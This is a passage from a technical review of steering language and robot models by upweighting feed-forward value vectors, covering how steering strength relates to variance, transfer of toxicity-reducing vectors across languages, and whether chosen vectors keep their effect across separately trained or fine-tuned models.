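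Jeong and colleagues also derive a reason why the same strength can have different effects even when the direction is right. In their idealised model, steering changes the probability of an action sequence $u$ from $\pi_0(u)$ to

$$\pi_\alpha(u) \propto \pi_0(u)\,e^{\alpha\psi(u)},$$

where $\psi(u)$ is the value of the quantity after those actions. The average of $\psi$ then rises at a rate equal to its variance:

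$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha[\psi] = \operatorname{Var}_\alpha(\psi).$$

A given steering strength has a large effect when the model spreads its probability across actions with different results, because the variance is high, and very little effect when almost all the probability is on one action. In a small simulation with 671 possible action sequences, strengths of 0, 4 and 8 moved a vehicle sideways by 0, 0.134 and 0.255 on average. At much higher strengths, the movement levelled off at 0.688 because the model was already choosing the most extreme sequence available.

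A small rise in a token's score raises its probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times that amount. Raising the score by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points at a probability of 50%, but only 0.1 points at 99%. A steering strength chosen on prompts where the model is uncertain may therefore seem to fail on prompts where it is confident. This doesn't explain the variation Tan and colleagues found, because they measured scores instead of probabilities.

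### Other languages

Vectors chosen using English words could affect another language if they also promote the equivalent words in that language. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found many such vectors in mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters and 196,608 value vectors. They trained a toxicity probe on English comments and took the 100 value vectors most similar to it. Thirty-six of these had positive average coefficients when the model continued toxic English prompts.

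Some of the 36 value vectors promote words with a shared theme in several languages. One has top tokens meaning "woman", "girl" and "female" in languages including English, Spanish, German, French, Russian and Dutch. Another promotes words about corruption and propaganda, including some in Russian.

Li and colleagues then added a fixed amount to the coefficients. When they subtracted from all 36 coefficients, the average toxicity score over 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032, although they had found the vectors using only English text. This is good evidence that the same vectors contribute to toxic text in many languages, though a control with random vectors would have helped rule out general disruption.

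Another of their experiments is closer to upweighting hand-picked vectors. They chose four vectors with sexual themes, added 5 to each coefficient, and prompted the model with "I want to" in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. Without steering, the continuations were harmless, such as wanting to be a doctor or a good man. With steering, all four were sexually explicit. One example per language shows that transfer is possible but not how often it happens.

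Li and colleagues also fine-tuned mGPT with DPO on English text alone. Across the 17 languages, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. The improvement was smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the languages with the least training text. To see why, they measured how often mGPT's representation of a sentence could be matched to that of its English translation. Toxicity fell more in languages with better matching (correlation 0.73).

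This pattern may not apply fully to upweighting, because DPO's success in another language depends on how the toxic vectors' keys respond to text in that language, and upweighting bypasses the keys. Upweighting still depends on the scores the value vector gives words in the other language.

In the earlier example, raising a coefficient from 0.1 to 3 multiplied the odds of a word with a static score of 0.5 by about 4.3. If the Hindi word for the same concept has a static score of 0.1, the same change multiplies its odds by only about 1.3. The English word gains more even when the model is writing in Hindi, so steering might also push the model to switch to English. Calculating the static scores of translated words would reveal this risk in advance, but this check is harder for languages whose words the model splits into several tokens.

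Research on language-specific neurons offers a way to detect unwanted switching. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) developed Neural FOXP2, a method for making Hindi or Spanish the default language of Llama 3 8B. They measure a default language by adding up the probabilities of all its tokens and subtracting those of all English tokens:

$$\Delta M = \sum_{w \in \text{Hindi}} p(w) - \sum_{w \in \text{English}} p(w).$$

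They calculate this for the first three tokens of a response. Someone testing "safe" vectors on Hindi prompts could compare $\Delta M$ with and without steering. A sharp fall with steering would mean the vectors promote English as well as safety.

Because single neurons often mix several concepts, Saha and colleagues train autoencoders and select separate sets of features for Hindi and Spanish. A Hindi feature must be more active on Hindi text than on English text with the same meaning, and raising it slightly must make Hindi tokens more likely. They report better results in both languages on translation, question answering, inference and summarisation. But because the features are selected separately for each language, these results don't show that features found for one language work in another.

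Transfer between languages also depends on the behaviour. Li and colleagues note that in earlier studies, training models in English to refuse malicious instructions transferred little to other languages. "Safe" vectors that reduce insults in Spanish may therefore not help a model refuse dangerous requests in Spanish.

### Models trained separately

A list of vector numbers from one model is useless in another model that someone trained from scratch, even if the two have the same design. The order of neurons in a feed-forward layer is arbitrary. The layer's output is a sum, and

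$$m_1v_1 + m_2v_2 = m_2v_2 + m_1v_1.$$

Swapping two neurons, along with their keys and value vectors, doesn't change the model's behaviour. Training starts from random weights, so chance determines which neuron promotes "low". Vector 5,674 promotes "low" and "lower" in π0-FAST but could promote anything in a separately trained copy.

Copying a value vector into a separately trained model doesn't reliably reproduce its effect, because the two models generally use different directions in the residual stream for the same concept. Their residual streams may also have different numbers of dimensions.

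The selection recipe can still carry over to a new model because it starts from words. Someone can search the top tokens of the new model's value vectors for "low", choose a new group of vectors, and tune a new strength. Researchers have used similar recipes this way on GPT-2, OpenVLA and π0-FAST. The recipe can fail if the new model spreads the concept over many neurons or splits the concept's words into several tokens.

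Some evidence suggests that the same concepts tend to be steerable in different models. Tan and colleagues found that the behaviours they could steer well in Llama 2 7B were largely the same ones they could steer well in Qwen 1.5 14B, although the models differ in size, design and training data. They used contrastive vectors, which they computed separately for each model, so the result supports reusing the method, but not the vectors, across models.

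### Models retrained from the same weights

Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from existing weights and keeps the neurons in the same order, so a vector's number still refers to the same neuron, though training may have changed what that neuron does.

Häon and colleagues compared PaliGemma with π0, the robot model developed from it. They sampled ten value vectors from each of the 18 layers in both models and looked for patterns in the top 30 tokens. Readable patterns were about equally common before and after robot training, even though the robot model outputs only movements. They estimate that robot training repurposed fewer than 25% of the neurons for predicting actions.

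Makowski and colleagues did a similar comparison between Qwen2.5-VL and DualVLN, the navigation model built on it. In each layer, they counted how many of the 18,944 value vectors had "forward", "left", "right", "stop" or an arrow symbol among their top 20 tokens. DualVLN still had vectors for the direction words, although it writes arrows instead. It had more vectors for arrows than Qwen2.5-VL, mainly in the last layers. It also had more vectors in the last layer for "stop", the only movement it still writes as a word.

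Both studies show that many word-related vectors remain to choose from after robot training. But they compared totals, which would stay the same if 100 vectors stopped promoting "left" and another 100 started. To show that a particular vector still promotes "left", a researcher would have to compare the same neuron's top tokens before and after robot training.

### Why the same top tokens can have a different effect

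A value vector can keep all its top tokens after retraining and still affect behaviour differently. In robot models, the clearest reason is that the top tokens are mostly words, while the model outputs movements.

Häon and colleagues also compared π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, by counting how often each token appeared among the top 100 tokens of the value vectors. Nearly all the most significant changes involved action tokens, which act directly on movement. Common words from the DROID instructions changed much less, appearing about 1.2 times as often as before. Someone who reads only the words would therefore miss the largest changes in the value vectors' top tokens.

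The invented scores below show how much this could matter for a "slow" vector:

| Token | Static score before fine-tuning | Static score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "slow" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Small movement | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Large movement | −0.10 | 0.15 |

Suppose we raise the vector's coefficient from 0 to 10. Before fine-tuning, this multiplies the odds of a small movement against a large one by $e^{3}$, or about 20. After fine-tuning, it multiplies them by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, so the "slow" vector now makes large movements more likely, even though "slow" would still be at the top of its list.

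Retraining the later layers can also change the gradient $g$, and therefore the vector's effect, even if $v_i$ stays the same. For example, the direction for "slow" might affect how the original model describes a moving car but have no effect on the robot model's actions.

A change in the neuron's key matters less, because upweighting overrides the coefficient. Upweighting could therefore still work after training that mainly changes when a vector activates, as DPO did for GPT-2's toxic vectors.

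Testing whether an intervention survives retraining takes four steps:

1. Compare the top tokens of each chosen vector before and after retraining. For a robot, include its static scores for action tokens.
2. Apply the old vectors at the old strength to the retrained model.
3. Keep the old vectors but tune the strength again.
4. Repeat the whole search in the retrained model, with matched random vectors as a control.

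If step 2 fails and step 3 works, only the strength needed updating. If only step 4 works, the concept still influences behaviour, but through other vectors. If all of them fail although the top tokens look the same, the retrained model probably represents the concept without using it to choose its output, or the recipe has missed the vectors that affect the output.

The physical robot tests left this question open because π0-FAST could not do the tasks on that arm before fine-tuning, so there was no earlier behaviour to compare. A simulator would make the test easier. Researchers could save several versions of a model during fine-tuning, starting with the first one that completes the task, and apply the same "slow" vectors to each. This would show whether the effect on speed fades, grows or reverses while the word "slow" stays at the top of the list.
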